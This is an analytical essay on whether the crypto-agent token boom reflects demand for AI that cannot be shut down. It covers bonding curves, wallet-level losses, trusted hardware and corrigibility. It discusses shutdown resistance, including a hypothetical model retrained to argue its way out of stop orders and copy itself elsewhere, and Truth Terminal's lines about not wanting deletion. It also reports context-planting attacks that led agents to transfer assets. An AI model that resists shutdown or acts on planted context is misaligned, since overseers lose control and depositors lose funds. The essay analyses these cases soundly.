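# Does crypto agent hype reveal real demand for AI that cannot be shut down?

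## What was sold as unstoppable AI, and what the question means

A crypto agent is a program that uses a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, to decide what to do, and that has access to a cryptocurrency wallet. Most of the well-known ones also have a token, a digital asset that people trade on a blockchain (a ledger shared by many computers so that no single company can alter it). Between 2024 and 2026, developers and promoters marketed these agents as sovereign, autonomous or unstoppable, and traders briefly valued the tokens at billions of dollars.

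Sellers advertised crypto agents as AI that nobody can switch off, but it is much less clear whether buyers were really paying for that. If they were, it matters for AI safety. Developers can train a model to accept shutdown, but anyone can now download capable models and retrain them, so the training lasts only as long as people want to keep it.

### How an agent works, and how it gets a token

Eliza, one of the most widely used open-source kits for building crypto agents, is a fair example of how these agents are built. As Gao, Walters and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Eliza*, a developer starts with a character file, which sets the agent's personality, background knowledge and posting style, and names the company that supplies the language model. A program called the runtime then combines incoming messages with stored memories and live data, such as market prices and the wallet balance,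 and passes all this to the model. The runtime carries out the action the model returns, such as replying on X or placing an order to buy a token.

Gao and colleagues, who include the framework's founder, stress that every part of Eliza is an ordinary program "under the full control of its user". Their sample code calls a model from Anthropic, which can close the user's account. So the engineers describe the kit in much more modest terms than those used to market the agents people built with it.

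The unusual part is the wallet, which lets anyone who has its private key, a long secret number, spend the money. Wu (2026) notes in *Where AI meets blockchain* that a typical agent controls its own wallet and makes payments without a person approving each one, though most deployments include spending limits and a list of permitted actions. Nobody can reverse a payment once the agent has sent it.

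An agent's token is separate from the agent, which need not be involved in creating it. Shen (2024) reported for Bloomberg that anyone can launch a coin easily and cheaply on the website Pump.fun, where an automated process sets the price according to demand. Virtuals Protocol, a platform for creating agents and selling tokens in them, has a more formal procedure. In Forkast's example, a developer pays 100 units of the platform's own currency, VIRTUAL, to create the agent's token. A formula raises the price as people buy. When the pool of money behind the token reaches 42,000 VIRTUAL, the software moves the token to an open exchange and locks the pool for ten years.

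None of those steps tests whether the agent is hard to stop. Coin Bureau points out that holding an agent's token does not automatically mean owning the business, and that an agent on Virtuals can do paid work without a token. An agent token is therefore a tradable asset linked to an agent, and the link may be only a shared name.

### From Truth Terminal to Automaton

The craze began with an art project. In March 2024 Andy Ayrey, an artist and web designer in rural New Zealand, set two copies of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus talking to each other, and the conversations drifted towards an obscene internet meme from the 1990s. On 17 June 2024, according to the timeline in Blockworks' *Preaching the Goatse gospel*, he gave a second model, trained partly on those conversations, an X account called Truth Terminal. In July the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen posted "FREE @truth_terminal" and sent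 it a $50,000 grant in bitcoin.

On 10 October somebody used Pump.fun to launch Goatseus Maximus (GOAT), a memecoin named after the meme. Memecoins have no product behind them and trade on a joke. Unchained reported that the listing named Truth Terminal as the token's creator, but Ayrey denied this within days in a post that ForkLog reproduced. He wrote that someone else had made the coin and tagged the bot, "which then endorsed it". Holders sent some of their GOAT to the bot's wallet. Promoters of other coins then sent it gifts too, hoping the bot would promote their tokens. CoinDesk (2024) put these gifts at hundreds of thousands of dollars.

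Truth Terminal, the agent that set off a boom in "sovereign" AI, had a person approving its posts on X. Blockworks and CoinDesk both reported at the time that Andy Ayrey approved them, and in an interview for the Collective Intelligence Project, *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, he explained that he generated several continuations and chose among them. Academic writing has still tended to take the agent's autonomy at face value. *Trustless Autonomy* (Hu, Liu and Rong, 2025), an interview study of people who build such agents, describes Truth Terminal as a chatbot that independently manages its X account and its wallet.

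ai16z came two weeks after GOAT, on 24 October by ElizaOS (2024)'s own account. The name is a pun on a16z, Andreessen's investment firm. The project was a DAO (decentralised autonomous organisation), a group that pools money and takes decisions through its token holders, and an AI imitation of Andreessen was supposed to lead it. "Supposed to" matters here. The Block's *Marc Andreessen shoutouts help AI-powered VC fund ai16z to nearly $100 million* (2024) reported the founder's plan to have the AI run the fund on members' advice, which is not the same as an AI running it. The founder was Shaw Walters, whose team also released Eliza for anyone to use. By late December, The Defiant reported, traders valued the ai16z token at more than $1 billion.

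Eliza and Virtuals turned a single curiosity into thousands of agents. Hu and colleagues give $10 billion as the combined market value of the sector in December 2024. (Market value here means the latest price multiplied by the number of tokens, which is not the amount that buyers put in.)

Some engineers were trying to build what the slogans described. They used trusted execution environments (TEEs), which are sealed parts of a processor designed so that the machine's owner cannot read or alter their contents. Flashbots, a blockchain research group, ran an experiment titled "Set The Pet Rock Free", which Hu and colleagues call the first complete version of an Eliza agent inside a TEE. Another project, Spore.fun, let TEE-based agents create new agents, each of which started by issuing a token on Pump.fun.

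The ai16z token peaked at $2.3 billion in January 2025, according to NeuronFeed, a directory of AI projects and not a strong source. On 28 January, Walters announced the project's new name, ElizaOS. CryptoSlate's *AI16z rebrands into ElizaOS as adoption grows* reported that the price had halved in the week before. The idea continued after the boom with Automaton, which appeared in February 2026. Its promoters presented it as an agent that has to earn its own running costs.

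The tokens have not vanished either. In *Web3 × AI Agents*, a survey they have since extended, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) counted 979 tokens worth $16.03 billion on 1 September 2026. That figure is not comparable with the $10 billion of December 2024, so it does not show that the sector grew. The survey covers a broader range of projects, and about three quarters of the value in those it classifies belongs to infrastructure, including general-purpose blockchains and computing networks. The total value of a fixed group of 275 tokens that they followed from April 2025 fell by 36.4%.

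### The places where someone can stop an agent

Promoters used "autonomous" and "sovereign" more or less interchangeably, but Hu and colleagues distinguish them. An autonomous agent acts without continuous supervision, though somebody may still be able to take control of it. Plenty of office software is autonomous in this sense. A sovereign agent operates where no higher power can override it. This is the stronger claim, and judging it requires asking who or what could stop the agent.

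It could come from the model. AI safety researchers call a system corrigible if it is disposed to accept correction, retraining and shutdown by the people entitled to order them. A model that obeyed anyone at all would be useless as well as unsafe. Trained shutdown acceptance is the part of corrigibility that concerns being stopped. The model has learned to halt when an entitled person tells it to, without stalling, arguing or tampering with the off switch. This tendency is stored in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so a copy of the weights includes it.

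It could also come from the operator, meaning whoever holds the wallet's key, the password to the X account or administrator access to the program. Whatever the model outputs, an operator can end the process, rewrite the character file or empty the wallet. A TEE can take some of these powers away. One developer told Hu and colleagues that he had no access even to his own agent's email or Twitter account. But he also described a system for controlling updates and execution through a single key, several keyholders or the rules of a DAO. Under that design the power to intervene still exists, though a committee may hold it.

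The remaining place to stop an agent is its infrastructure: the hosting, the access to a model and the money that pays for both. Hu and colleagues observe that a company supplying a model over the internet has a kill switch, because banning the account halts the agent at once. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and retrain, remove that dependence, but others are harder to remove. A blockchain may be very hard to stop, but most of what people build on it runs elsewhere. Wu gives the example of October 2025, when a failure at Amazon's cloud service took down Coinbase, Robinhood and several other crypto platforms within minutes while Bitcoin and Ethereum kept running. An agent on an ordinary cloud server has the same weakness, and an agent that rents its own computing stops when its wallet is empty.

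An agent is unstoppable by infrastructure when the way it is hosted and funded means no single person can halt it, regardless of how the model itself tends to behave. For example, a bakery's flour-ordering agent would be unstoppable in this sense if no single person could shut down its hosting or cut off its funding, even if the model would stop when asked.

Suppose the baker's nephew sets it up on rented machines in several countries, lets it pay the rent from its own wallet, and keeps no keys. The model would stop if the baker told it to, but the nephew's program passes it only stock levels and supplier prices, never messages from the baker, and starts it afresh every morning, so the flour keeps coming. Suppose instead that the nephew has retrained the model to talk its way out of every order to stop, and runs it on a laptop next to the till. The baker can stop it by unplugging the laptop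 and taking out the battery, unless the program has already copied itself somewhere else.

Truth Terminal was closer to the laptop, because Ayrey could turn it off. He recalled in the CIP interview that an early version produced lines about not wanting him to delete it and feeling sad when he turned it off. These lines are weak evidence of resistance, because he had trained the model on his own chats and a sentence about deletion is not an attempt to prevent it.

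The two properties are separate but related. Once the operator has given up the keys and no host can shut the agent down, it can be stopped only if the model complies with an order to stop, and only if the program lets that order reach the model. In this situation, someone might also have replaced the model with a derivative, a modified copy of an open-weight model made by further training or by editing the weights. A derivative may not keep the acceptance of shutdown that the original developer trained into the model.

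### What the buyers might have wanted

Someone who bought GOAT, ai16z or a token on Virtuals may have wanted to resell it at a higher price. For that purpose, the agent's independence only had to make a good story. Blockworks argued at the time that, with millions of memecoins on offer, a buyer could justify choosing GOAT because AI agents had been "months in the making" of it. Ayrey's approval of the posts mattered little as long as the next buyer also liked the story.

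Other buyers may have wanted the agent's services, such as market analysis or automated trading. They need the agent to be reliable. They also have good reason to want an off switch they can use, because nobody can reverse its payments.

Another reason to want unstoppable AI is protection from the operator. Crypto has a long history of founders who dump their holdings on the public or run off with deposits, and one developer whom Hu and colleagues interviewed said that people trust these agents because the agents, not humans, hold the keys. A buyer with this motive wants an agent that the founder can't shut down, as a means of protecting his money. He might welcome a shutdown switch that depositors could use by majority vote, and none of his reasons count against a model that accepts shutdown.

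Finally, somebody might want the agent to be free of human control for its own sake, and be willing to give something up for it. This is intrinsic demand, and it is the only one of these wishes that is for non-corrigible AI in itself. It is also the only one that naturally extends from the machines the agent runs on to the model's weights. A model that halts whenever its maker asks is not free, however it is hosted, so a buyer who cares about its freedom has a reason to want its trained acceptance of shutdown removed.

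The same person can hold several of these wishes at once, and a purchase looks the same on the blockchain whichever wish prompted it. Telling them apart requires cases where the wishes conflict and a buyer gives up profit, service or safety so that the agent can be free. Andreessen's $50,000 is about the closest example from the early craze, because it was a gift rather than a purchase and he had just posted the word "FREE". But Helm, who reported the story for The Information, read it as an apparent bid to help fund Ayrey's project, and a rich man might support a bot he finds funny without caring whether it is free.

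## The case that it was ordinary speculation

The simplest explanation of the craze is that words like "sovereign" and "unstoppable" were advertising for tokens, which people bought because they expected others to pay more for them later. If so, buyers did not need to want an AI that answers to no one, or even believe that one existed.

GOAT, the token that began the boom, looks like ordinary speculation. Its anonymous developer had no link to Truth Terminal beyond tagging it in a post, according to DL News' *AI agent tokens drop 50% in weeks*. Traders valued the token at $1.2 billion at its peak, but buying it did not make Truth Terminal more independent, and Ayrey could still turn the agent off.

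Traders also moved quickly from one story to the next. Blockworks' *AI agent sector suffers 44% market cap wipeout* (2025) lists the fashionable reasons for buying AI tokens over the previous year. The tokens were first a side bet on Nvidia and OpenAI, then memecoins, agents, kits for building agents, investment DAOs and swarms of agents. By January 2025 the fashion was "DeFAI", or agents that use decentralised finance (DeFi), the trading and lending programs that run on blockchains. This switching suggests that traders were looking for the next price rise, because someone who cared about an agent's freedom would have had little reason to swap it for a lending bot within weeks.

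Some people in the industry said at the time that the boom was ordinary speculation. Haseeb Qureshi, managing partner of the crypto investment firm Dragonfly, thought the agents were chatbots with memecoins attached that did little on their own besides post on X, according to The Block's *AI agent tokens reel from a steep market correction* (2025).

### How a bonding curve pays early buyers

New tokens on Pump.fun and Virtuals start on a bonding curve, a formula that sets the price from the number of tokens sold so far. Purchases raise the price and sales lower it. Buyers get tokens directly from the program that runs the launch, so they don't need to find a seller, and they can sell them back to the program at the formula's current price.

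Platforms use different formulas. In a simple invented one, the price of the next token, in dollars, is the number already sold divided by 100,000. The first token costs almost nothing, and after 10,000 sales the price is 10 cents. The price rises as an order goes through, so a buyer pays the average of the starting and finishing prices per token.

Ann buys the first 10,000 tokens, which raises the price from zero to 10 cents. She pays an average of 5 cents per token, or $500 in total. Other people then buy 20,000 tokens for $4,000, raising the price to 30 cents. Ben arrives last and pays $3,500 for 10,000 tokens, which raises the price to 40 cents. A price-tracking site would now list the token's total market value as $16,000 (40,000 tokens at 40 cents), although buyers have put in only $8,000.

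Now Ann sells her 10,000 tokens, which brings the price down from 40 cents to 30. She receives $3,500, a profit of $3,000. The crowd gets nervous and sells too, for $4,000, which is what it paid. Ben sells last, with the price falling from 10 cents to zero, and gets $500. He has lost $3,000, the amount Ann made. If he had sold before the crowd, he would have lost only $1,000, and the crowd would have lost the other $2,000.

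These sums would be the same whether the agent was brilliant or didn't exist, unless its earnings reached the people who hold the token. The platform earns money either way. If it charges 1% on every trade, it collects $160 from the $8,000 of purchases and $8,000 of sales, which leaves the traders as a group $160 poorer. Ann may also have launched the token, since its creator can buy at the bottom of the curve before anyone else has heard of it.

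After a token moves to an open exchange, purchases still raise its price and sales still lower it. *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (Yu, Zhao and Sui, 2026) points out that buyers on Virtuals must acquire VIRTUAL before they can buy any agent's token. A popular launch therefore creates demand for VIRTUAL even if the agent never works. The paper also notes that platforms earn fees on trading volume whether their users gain or lose.

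### The rise and fall in market value

Agent tokens lost most of their value within months. Estimates of the loss differ because there is no agreed list of which tokens belong to the sector. Blockworks took its figures from Cookie.fun, a site that tracks agent tokens, while The Block published a different total. BeInCrypto's *AI Agent Market Plunges 77%, but Could a Comeback Be Ahead?* used data from CoinGecko, which lists prices for thousands of coins. The most recent values come from CoinGecko's "AI Agents" category listings in English (*Top AI Agents Coins by Market Cap*) and Danish (*Førende AI Agents-coins efter markedsværdi*).

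| Date | Total value of agent tokens | Whose count |
|---|---|---|
| 6 January 2025 | about $20 billion | Cookie.fun, in Blockworks |
| About a week later | $11.3 billion | Cookie.fun, in Blockworks |
| 13 January 2025 | $12.55 billion, from over $15 billion earlier that month | The Block |
| Spring 2025 | $4.4 billion | CoinGecko, in BeInCrypto |
| July 2026 | $2.79 billion | CoinGecko |
| September 2026 | $3.12 billion | CoinGecko |

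The January fall was not part of a general crypto crash. Bitcoin stayed at around $95,000 that week, according to The Block, while ai16z fell from $2.26 to $1.10. VIRTUAL, which had traded above $5, fell by about half in the same week. CoinGecko's *Top AI Agent Launchpad Coins by Market Cap* listed it at $0.59 in June 2026. VIRTUAL's total value was about $2.6 billion on 13 January 2025, after its price had first halved, and Wu puts it at between $500 million and $800 million in 2026.

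Counts based on other lists give quite different totals. DL News put the sector's peak at $10 billion, half of Cookie.fun's figure, and reported that 90% of agent tokens had fallen to nearly nothing. *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites $8.6 billion for December 2024, less than the $10 billion in Hu and colleagues' interview study. BeInCrypto reported $4.4 billion, but the Cookie.fun figures by blockchain that it gave the same day add up to only about $2.6 billion.

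At the other extreme, CoinMarketCap's *AI Tokens Lead for a Second Day as Crypto Stalls* gives a figure of $25 billion for September 2026. That figure covers every token with an AI label, including those of computing networks that have no agent, so comparing it with the $20 billion of January 2025 does not show that the sector had recovered.

Even CoinGecko's narrower category is an imperfect measure of agents. In September 2026, the token of Venice.ai, a service that sells access to AI models, made up about a quarter of the category's value. The 2026 figures support only the conclusion that the whole category was then worth about a sixth of what Cookie.fun had counted at the peak.

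### What 925,323 wallets gained and lost

A fall in total value does not show who lost money, or how much. Yu and colleagues, who followed individual wallets, have the best evidence on this. Two of the three work at Pantera Capital, a crypto investment firm, and the third works at Ava Labs, a blockchain company, so they had little reason to make the sector look bad.

They started from about 1,900 AI-branded crypto projects with a traded token, plus a database of venture-funded ones, and narrowed these to 1,035 that offered trading or investment services in DeFi. They chose ten prominent projects from this group to examine more closely, but did not claim that the ten were representative.

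Only three of the ten (Eliza, Axelrod and Alpha Arena) actively traded with pooled money. Two more followed passive strategies, such as moving deposits to wherever they earned interest. The other five gave advice or simulated trades, and one, TrueNorth, needed the user's approval to execute anything. When an agent's wallet was public, Yu and colleagues could see its trades but could not tell whether software or a person had made them.

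When the researchers interviewed them, the builders were modest about what their agents could do. Eliza's team said that "LLMs cannot trade well" without human insight. Developers had launched more than 17,000 agents on Virtuals by September 2025, but the Virtuals team said that most agents on the platform were basic connections to other services. Buyers had no way to check whether an agent was autonomous, and the builders themselves did not defend that label for most agents.

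Yu and colleagues examined profits and losses on the tokens of eleven projects on the Solana blockchain. Seven used Eliza, and the others were Truth Terminal, Zerebro, Lola and Nuclease DAO. They left out the agents on Virtuals because people hold VIRTUAL for many reasons and it is hard to connect a holding with any particular agent. Together, the eleven tokens had 925,323 holder wallets.

The researchers inferred trades from each wallet's balance at the end of each day. If the balance went up, they counted a purchase at that day's median price, and if it went down, they counted a sale. They matched each sale with the oldest tokens in the wallet. Suppose someone buys 100 tokens at $1 and another 100 at $3, then sells 100 at $2. The sale uses up the $1 tokens, for a profit of $100. The remaining tokens cost $3 each and are now worth $2, a paper loss of $100, so the wallet's total profit is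 zero.

At the height of the boom, holders had a combined gain of at least $2.4 billion (the paper also gives $3.85 billion for this peak). By the end of February 2026, they had a combined loss of $191.7 million. About 62% of wallets had lost money, 28% had gained and the rest had broken even exactly. Among the wallets that gained, the top 1% (2,590 wallets) took $1.81 billion, or 81.4% of the profits. The most profitable of them made $158.2 million on ai16z.

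Most traders who lost money lost very little. The median result was a loss of $3.93 on ai16z and of one cent on Truth Terminal's token. The largest median loss among the eleven was $29.69, on Aiccelerate DAO. Yu and colleagues' figures show a median of exactly zero for two of the smaller platforms, although they write that median returns were negative on every platform.

The $191.7 million also depends heavily on one project. Aiccelerate DAO has about 1% of the wallets but accounts for roughly $166 million of the loss, based on multiplying each project's average result by its number of wallets. A single Aiccelerate wallet shows a loss of $56.7 million. Some of this may be money that nobody spent, because the method cannot distinguish a purchase from a gift or a transfer. If a founder received a million free tokens when the price was $1, the method would count them as a $1 million purchase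 and then record a large loss when the price collapsed.

The uneven distribution of gains is a more reliable finding than the total. In each of the three largest projects, the top 1% of winning wallets took between 78% and 84% of the gains. Yu and colleagues compare this pattern to Ponzi and pyramid schemes, though they say explicitly that they are not accusing the platforms of designing it.

Axelrod's token was worth $22.7 million at its peak, while the agent's wallet never held more than $2,244. For established DeFi services, the ratio of token value to assets is below one. People were clearly not buying agent tokens as shares in an investment fund, but this does not settle why they were buying them. Someone who loved the idea of a free agent might also pay far more than its wallet held.

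The timing of the peaks is better evidence for speculation. Seven of ten agent tokens that Yu and colleagues tracked on Eliza and Virtuals peaked between 26 December 2024 and 14 January 2025, although the agents had different owners and did different things. The tokens in their wallet study then fell by 93% on average, while Solana's own currency fell by 54%. If buyers had been judging how independent or useful each agent was, some tokens should have risen while others fell. They moved together, as one would expect if buyers were following a fashion.

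### Activity that software can produce

Defenders of the agents could point to the activity on Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents, laid out like Reddit, that opened on 27 January 2026 and reported more than 2.3 million posts within about two months. Thousands of agents discussing their own consciousness might at first suggest that many people want AI with a life of its own.

Ayan (2026), in *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform*, collected 2.19 million posts from the platform and found that 62.8% were token operations. Outside developers had introduced a scheme called MBC-20, in which an agent claims new tokens by posting a short line of code with the token's name and an amount. A separate program reads the posts and credits the agent, which can then collect the tokens on a blockchain if it has linked a wallet. On 9 February, the busiest day, token operations made up 96% of posts.

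Token operations and posts in ordinary language came largely from different agents. Almost 64% of the agents that posted did only token operations, and fewer than 4% did both. Only 8.2% of the token posts got any comments, compared with 61.3% of the posts in ordinary language.

Still, Ayan's percentage is a share of posts, which are a poor measure of what people want. An operator can set an agent to claim tokens all day at very little cost, so a few keen operators could produce an enormous number of posts. Ordinary conversation also lasted better than token claims. By March the daily numbers of conversational and token posts were about equal, and agents that did both tended to shift towards conversation. About 7% of the conversation concerned consciousness, identity and memory, slightly less than the share about cryptocurrency. Somebody was paying to run those agents after the rush for tokens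 had passed, although Ayan could not determine how many were acting on their own and how many were directed by a person.

Activity on Pump.fun, where GOAT began, is even harder to interpret. In *Manufactured Authenticity*, Long and Huang (2026) studied 996,834 tokens from 50,895 wallets, each of which had launched at least 15. They measured how fast each wallet launched tokens, how often it left the description blank, how often it used stock promotional phrases and how much its descriptions varied. A clustering program then sorted the wallets into four groups based on these habits.

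The fastest group launched a median of 29 tokens per active day, about five minutes apart. A second group launched tokens more slowly, mostly without descriptions. A third relied on phrases such as "Welcome to the future of", and the last, which Long and Huang call organic-style, was slower and wrote more varied text. The site shows each token's name, picture, age and market value on a small card, but not how many other tokens the same wallet has launched.

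Tokens with stock phrases were the most likely to attract replies (71.6% got at least one), but the least likely to sell well enough to leave the bonding curve. Only 1.1% did, against 3.2% for the fastest launchers. Ownership was also concentrated in a sample of 4,000 tokens, even leaving out the supply that the launch program still held. It was most spread out for the organic-style tokens, but even there the median token was about as concentrated as if five or six holders had owned equal shares. For the slow stream of tokens without descriptions, the equivalent was about three.

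Long and Huang studied tokens of every sort, most with no AI attached, and their sample leaves out the great majority of creators, who launched only one token. They do not claim to know what anyone intended. The link between stock phrases and the number of replies disappeared once they controlled for launch month, description length and whether there was a picture.

The difficulty of counting people does carry over to agent tokens. Firms sell software that coordinates many wallets and produces activity resembling public interest, and Pump.fun does not check the identity of people who create tokens. Long and Huang found that the busiest 0.1% of creator wallets produced 26.6% of all launches on the site. The activity on a crowded token page may come from a handful of people, and the 925,323 wallets in Yu and colleagues' study certainly belong to fewer than 925,323 people. The size of the boom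 is therefore a poor measure of how many buyers there were, and a worse one of how many of them cared about an agent's freedom.

### A bubble can form around something people want

The main objection to this argument is that a crash doesn't prove there was no demand. British investors lost fortunes on railway shares in the 1840s and internet shares collapsed in 2000, but people kept travelling by train and shopping online. In both cases speculators had overpaid for something the public did want, and buyers of agent tokens may have overpaid for an early version of something people will want.

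This is a good objection, and it can't be answered with price figures. People could measure demand for railways by counting passengers instead of looking at share prices. For agents, the equivalent is to look for people who kept using or building them once there was little hope of getting rich from a token.

For their survey, Shen and colleagues searched the code-sharing site GitHub as well as token listings. They found 441 projects that had published code but had no token, and developers had updated 266 of these within the previous six months. They also counted 530,266 agents in a new public register of agent identities and 432,913 payments on one blockchain through a system that lets agents pay for online services. But registered agents may not be in use, and Shen and colleagues say the amount of money moving through these systems is still small.

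Use of AI services run by crypto companies has grown too. EconoTimes' *Seven Crypto-Native AI Providers Processed 226 Billion Tokens a Day in October* (2026) puts the providers' volume at 7.5 times its January level. (Tokens here are the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes, not coins.) But the same article reports that OpenRouter, a general service that passes requests to many models, grew about twentyfold between the start of the year and early September. Crypto companies therefore seem to be getting a smaller share of a growing market.

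The objection is right about part of the market. Some people do want AI agents that can hold money and pay for things, and they still wanted them after the bubble burst. But none of these measures shows whether people wanted agents that nobody can stop. A developer who publishes a payment agent on GitHub has probably kept the password to it and can still stop it. To show that people wanted unstoppable AI, one would need to find users who chose an agent because nobody could stop it and kept using it after its token became worthless.

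A stronger version of the objection is that sellers chose the words "sovereign" and "unstoppable" over "reliable" or "cheap", presumably because those words sold. Speculators try to guess what other people will find exciting, and if enough of them guessed that unstoppable AI was exciting, they may have been right about some people. This suggests that the idea has an audience. But people can enjoy a story about a runaway bot without wanting one to exist, just as they can enjoy disaster films without wanting disasters, and a trader could have bought the token purely because he thought other traders would.

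Prices since the crash offer a little more evidence. Shen and colleagues followed a group of prominent projects from April 2025 to September 2026. Among the survivors, the median agent that trades or manages investments kept 9% of its value, while the median project that supplies ways of checking an agent's identity, work or reputation kept 53%. There were only a few projects of each type, and a token can keep its price for reasons unrelated to its purpose. But if the difference is real, buyers were more willing to keep paying for ways to check agents than for the agents themselves.

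## The case that buyers wanted protection from the people who run the agent

People who pay for ways to check agents are probably worried about the people behind them, which is reasonable given crypto's history of founders running off with money. A buyer who had lost money that way might like an agent that even its founder couldn't touch. To him, "unstoppable" would mean much the same as "tamper-proof", and he would have no opinion on whether the agent itself should be free.

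This demand is instrumental, meaning that buyers want unstoppability for something else it secures. It also explains why some engineers sealed agents inside trusted execution environments (TEEs). Speculation explains this badly, because a slogan was enough to sell a token, and sealing an agent is difficult work that is of no use to a trader who only wants to resell.

### What thirteen builders said about trust

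The most direct evidence on motives is an interview study by Hu and colleagues. They interviewed thirteen people with experience deploying such agents, for 60 to 90 minutes each. To recruit them, the researchers emailed known developers and asked them to suggest others. Most interviewees were developers, founders or researchers, and the group also included a manager at a DeFi company and the co-founder of an investment company. The researchers asked what had first drawn them to these agents, what had been difficult, and what would happen if something went wrong.

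They also transcribed ten public recordings, eight from a 2025 conference called Agentic Ethereum and two that interviewees recommended. The speakers included Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum. Shaw Walters, the founder of Eliza, appears in three of the ten, so these are not ten independent opinions.

Hu and colleagues identified trust as the main motive, and it had several sources. A developer at a cloud provider said that "AIs are not going to trick people like humans do". The developer who pointed out that agents hold the keys liked that nobody would dump their tokens. Others trusted the sealed hardware, or distrusted any system that a single company could edit. A developer who raised the problem of depositors' money asked how anyone could know that an agent had no back door, and said the only solution was to run it in a TEE and prove each decision cryptographically.

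Some builders also valued being able to see what an agent did. The creator of a blockchain social app said the big advantage was that everyone could see votes and payments and compare them with what the agent was supposed to do. One of the recorded talks described DeepGov, a project in which configurable "AI politicians" help distribute funds. Its co-founder argued that people can trust them because anyone can inspect their settings and rerun their decisions. Buterin used the slogan "AI as the engine, humans as the steering wheel" in his talk to argue for keeping humans in control.

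This is weak evidence about buyers, although it fits the instrumental reading well. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their sample was small, that recruiting through personal contacts tends to bring in similar people, and that most interviewees were developers and industry pioneers. When a builder says that people trust agents because agents hold the keys, he is reporting what he thinks his customers believe. Hu and colleagues cite four of the thirteen interviewees where they name trust as the main motive. Five of the thirteen also worked for companies that supply decentralised computing or hosting. One of the five was the developer who called a TEE the only cure, and though he may well be right, he was recommending his own industry's product.

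The interviews also contain some evidence against the idea that buyers wanted protection from the people who run the agent. The DeFi manager said that people used to crypto treat the money they put into an agent as a game token and don't much care if they lose it. Someone who calls his holdings "fun tokens" is not very worried about the founder's access to the keys.

Buyers who believe the tokens "won't be dumped" also expect more than the technology can deliver. If only the agent can use its wallet, the founder can't sell the tokens in that wallet. But a founder who bought other tokens cheaply at the bottom of the bonding curve, as Ann may have done in the earlier example, can sell them from a personal wallet at any time. The agent might also sell, since the language model controls its holdings.

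### Why an operator might want to tie his own hands

The trust argument is strongest where people give an agent money to manage. Economists would call this a commitment problem, because the operator would do better if he could make a credible promise.

Suppose an agent trades a pool of deposits and earns 20% a year (all the numbers here are invented). The depositors receive 15% on their money and the operator keeps the other 5% as his fee. He also holds the key to the wallet, so he could take the whole pool and vanish. If he did, he would lose his reputation, which is worth $19,000 to him in future business.

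With $20,000 in the pool, an honest operator gets a $1,000 fee and keeps a reputation worth $19,000, which together equal what he would get by stealing. With any more in the pool, theft pays better. At $200,000, he would gain $200,000 by stealing, compared with $29,000 by staying honest. Depositors can see the balance on the blockchain, and if they understand his incentives, they will stop adding money at $20,000. Promising to be honest doesn't help him, because a thief would make the same promise.

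If the agent could trade just as well with $200,000, this mistrust costs everyone money. A pool of $20,000 earns the depositors $3,000 a year and the operator $1,000. Suppose he gives up the key in a way that depositors can verify, so that the wallet can pay only for trades, his fee and depositors' withdrawals. They can then put in the full $200,000 without fear that he will steal it. They earn $30,000 a year and he earns $10,000. He is $9,000 a year better off, and would gladly spend part of that on the technology that stops him from stealing.

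An honest founder could therefore have a good commercial reason to advertise that he has no control over his agent, and his customers could have a good reason to pay more for it, even though nobody in the example values the agent's freedom for its own sake.

The agent also doesn't need to be unstoppable. The operator gave up the power to take the money, which is different from the power to switch the agent off. The developer in the interview study who said that the agent holds the keys and so won't dump its tokens also said that his team controlled whether their agent kept running and therefore remained legally responsible for it. Depositors have reason to fear an off switch only if the operator could use it against them, for example by refusing to restart the agent until they paid him or by halting it while it held a risky investment.

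Most depositors could not put a figure on a stranger's reputation and would think about the odds of theft instead. Someone who deposits $1,000 stands to gain $150 in a good year and to lose $1,000 if the operator runs off. The deposit makes sense only if the chance of theft is below about 13%. If he puts it at 20%, he should expect to lose $80 on average and will stay away. If sealing the wallet cuts the chance to 5%, he should expect to gain $92.50, so even imperfect protection can be enough to bring him in.

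In practice, the pool often held very little to steal. Axelrod's wallet, for example, never held more than a tiny fraction of its token's peak value. Most of the money in the boom went into tokens rather than deposits with an agent. The danger for token holders was that insiders would sell first, and sealing the agent's wallet only partly protects against that. The commitment argument explains well why somebody would want a sealed agent to manage savings, but it is less good at explaining why so many people bought agent tokens.

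### What a sealed processor guarantees

Giving up the key is only useful if depositors can tell that the operator has done it, which is what a TEE is for. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) describes a TEE as a replacement for a promise to run particular code exactly as written. The survey comes from the Initiative for CryptoCurrencies and Contracts (IC3), a research group spread across several universities, and some of the survey's authors work for blockchain companies.

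A trusted execution environment (TEE) keeps out even the machine's operating system, so the operator cannot access a wallet key stored inside. It also offers remote attestation, which lets someone elsewhere check what is running. The hardware signs a statement linking the program's output to a fingerprint of its code, and that fingerprint changes if the operator changes even one line.

In the example, the operator would publish the agent's code, and a depositor (or an expert he trusts) would read it to check that it only trades, pays the fee and honours withdrawals. The depositor would then compare the code's fingerprint with the one in the signed statement. If they match, he knows that the published code is running unaltered. If the operator keeps the code secret, the statement is much less useful, because it proves that some program is running unaltered without showing what the program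 does.

TEEs have known weaknesses. Allen and colleagues explain that the TEEs now common in data centres protect against hostile software, but that their designers accepted weaker protection against someone with physical access to the machine. Depositors therefore have to trust whoever guards the building. They also have to trust the manufacturer, and researchers have found flaws that let an attacker extract secrets using software alone. A TEE reduces the chance of theft, as in the example where it falls from 20% to 5%, but does not eliminate it.

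An operator with no access to the agent's wallet may still be able to profit at the depositors' expense. Allen and colleagues discuss a result by Fábrega and colleagues about investment programs that many people share. Outsiders can copy a public strategy or trade ahead of it, and the people who know a private strategy can do the same. For example, an operator who knows that his agent is about to buy a certain coin could buy it first, then sell at the higher price created by the agent's purchase. Fábrega and colleagues suggest adding random variation to the trades inside the TEE to make them harder for insiders to predict.

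The agent also has to read messages from outside, and the seal doesn't ensure that they are true, so a thief who can't steal the key may still be able to trick the agent into using it for him. In Spore.fun, the project in which agents create new agents, people on Twitter kept telling an agent about "Betty's token" until it behaved as if it owned the token. Allen and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers planted false context in Eliza agents and got them to transfer assets.

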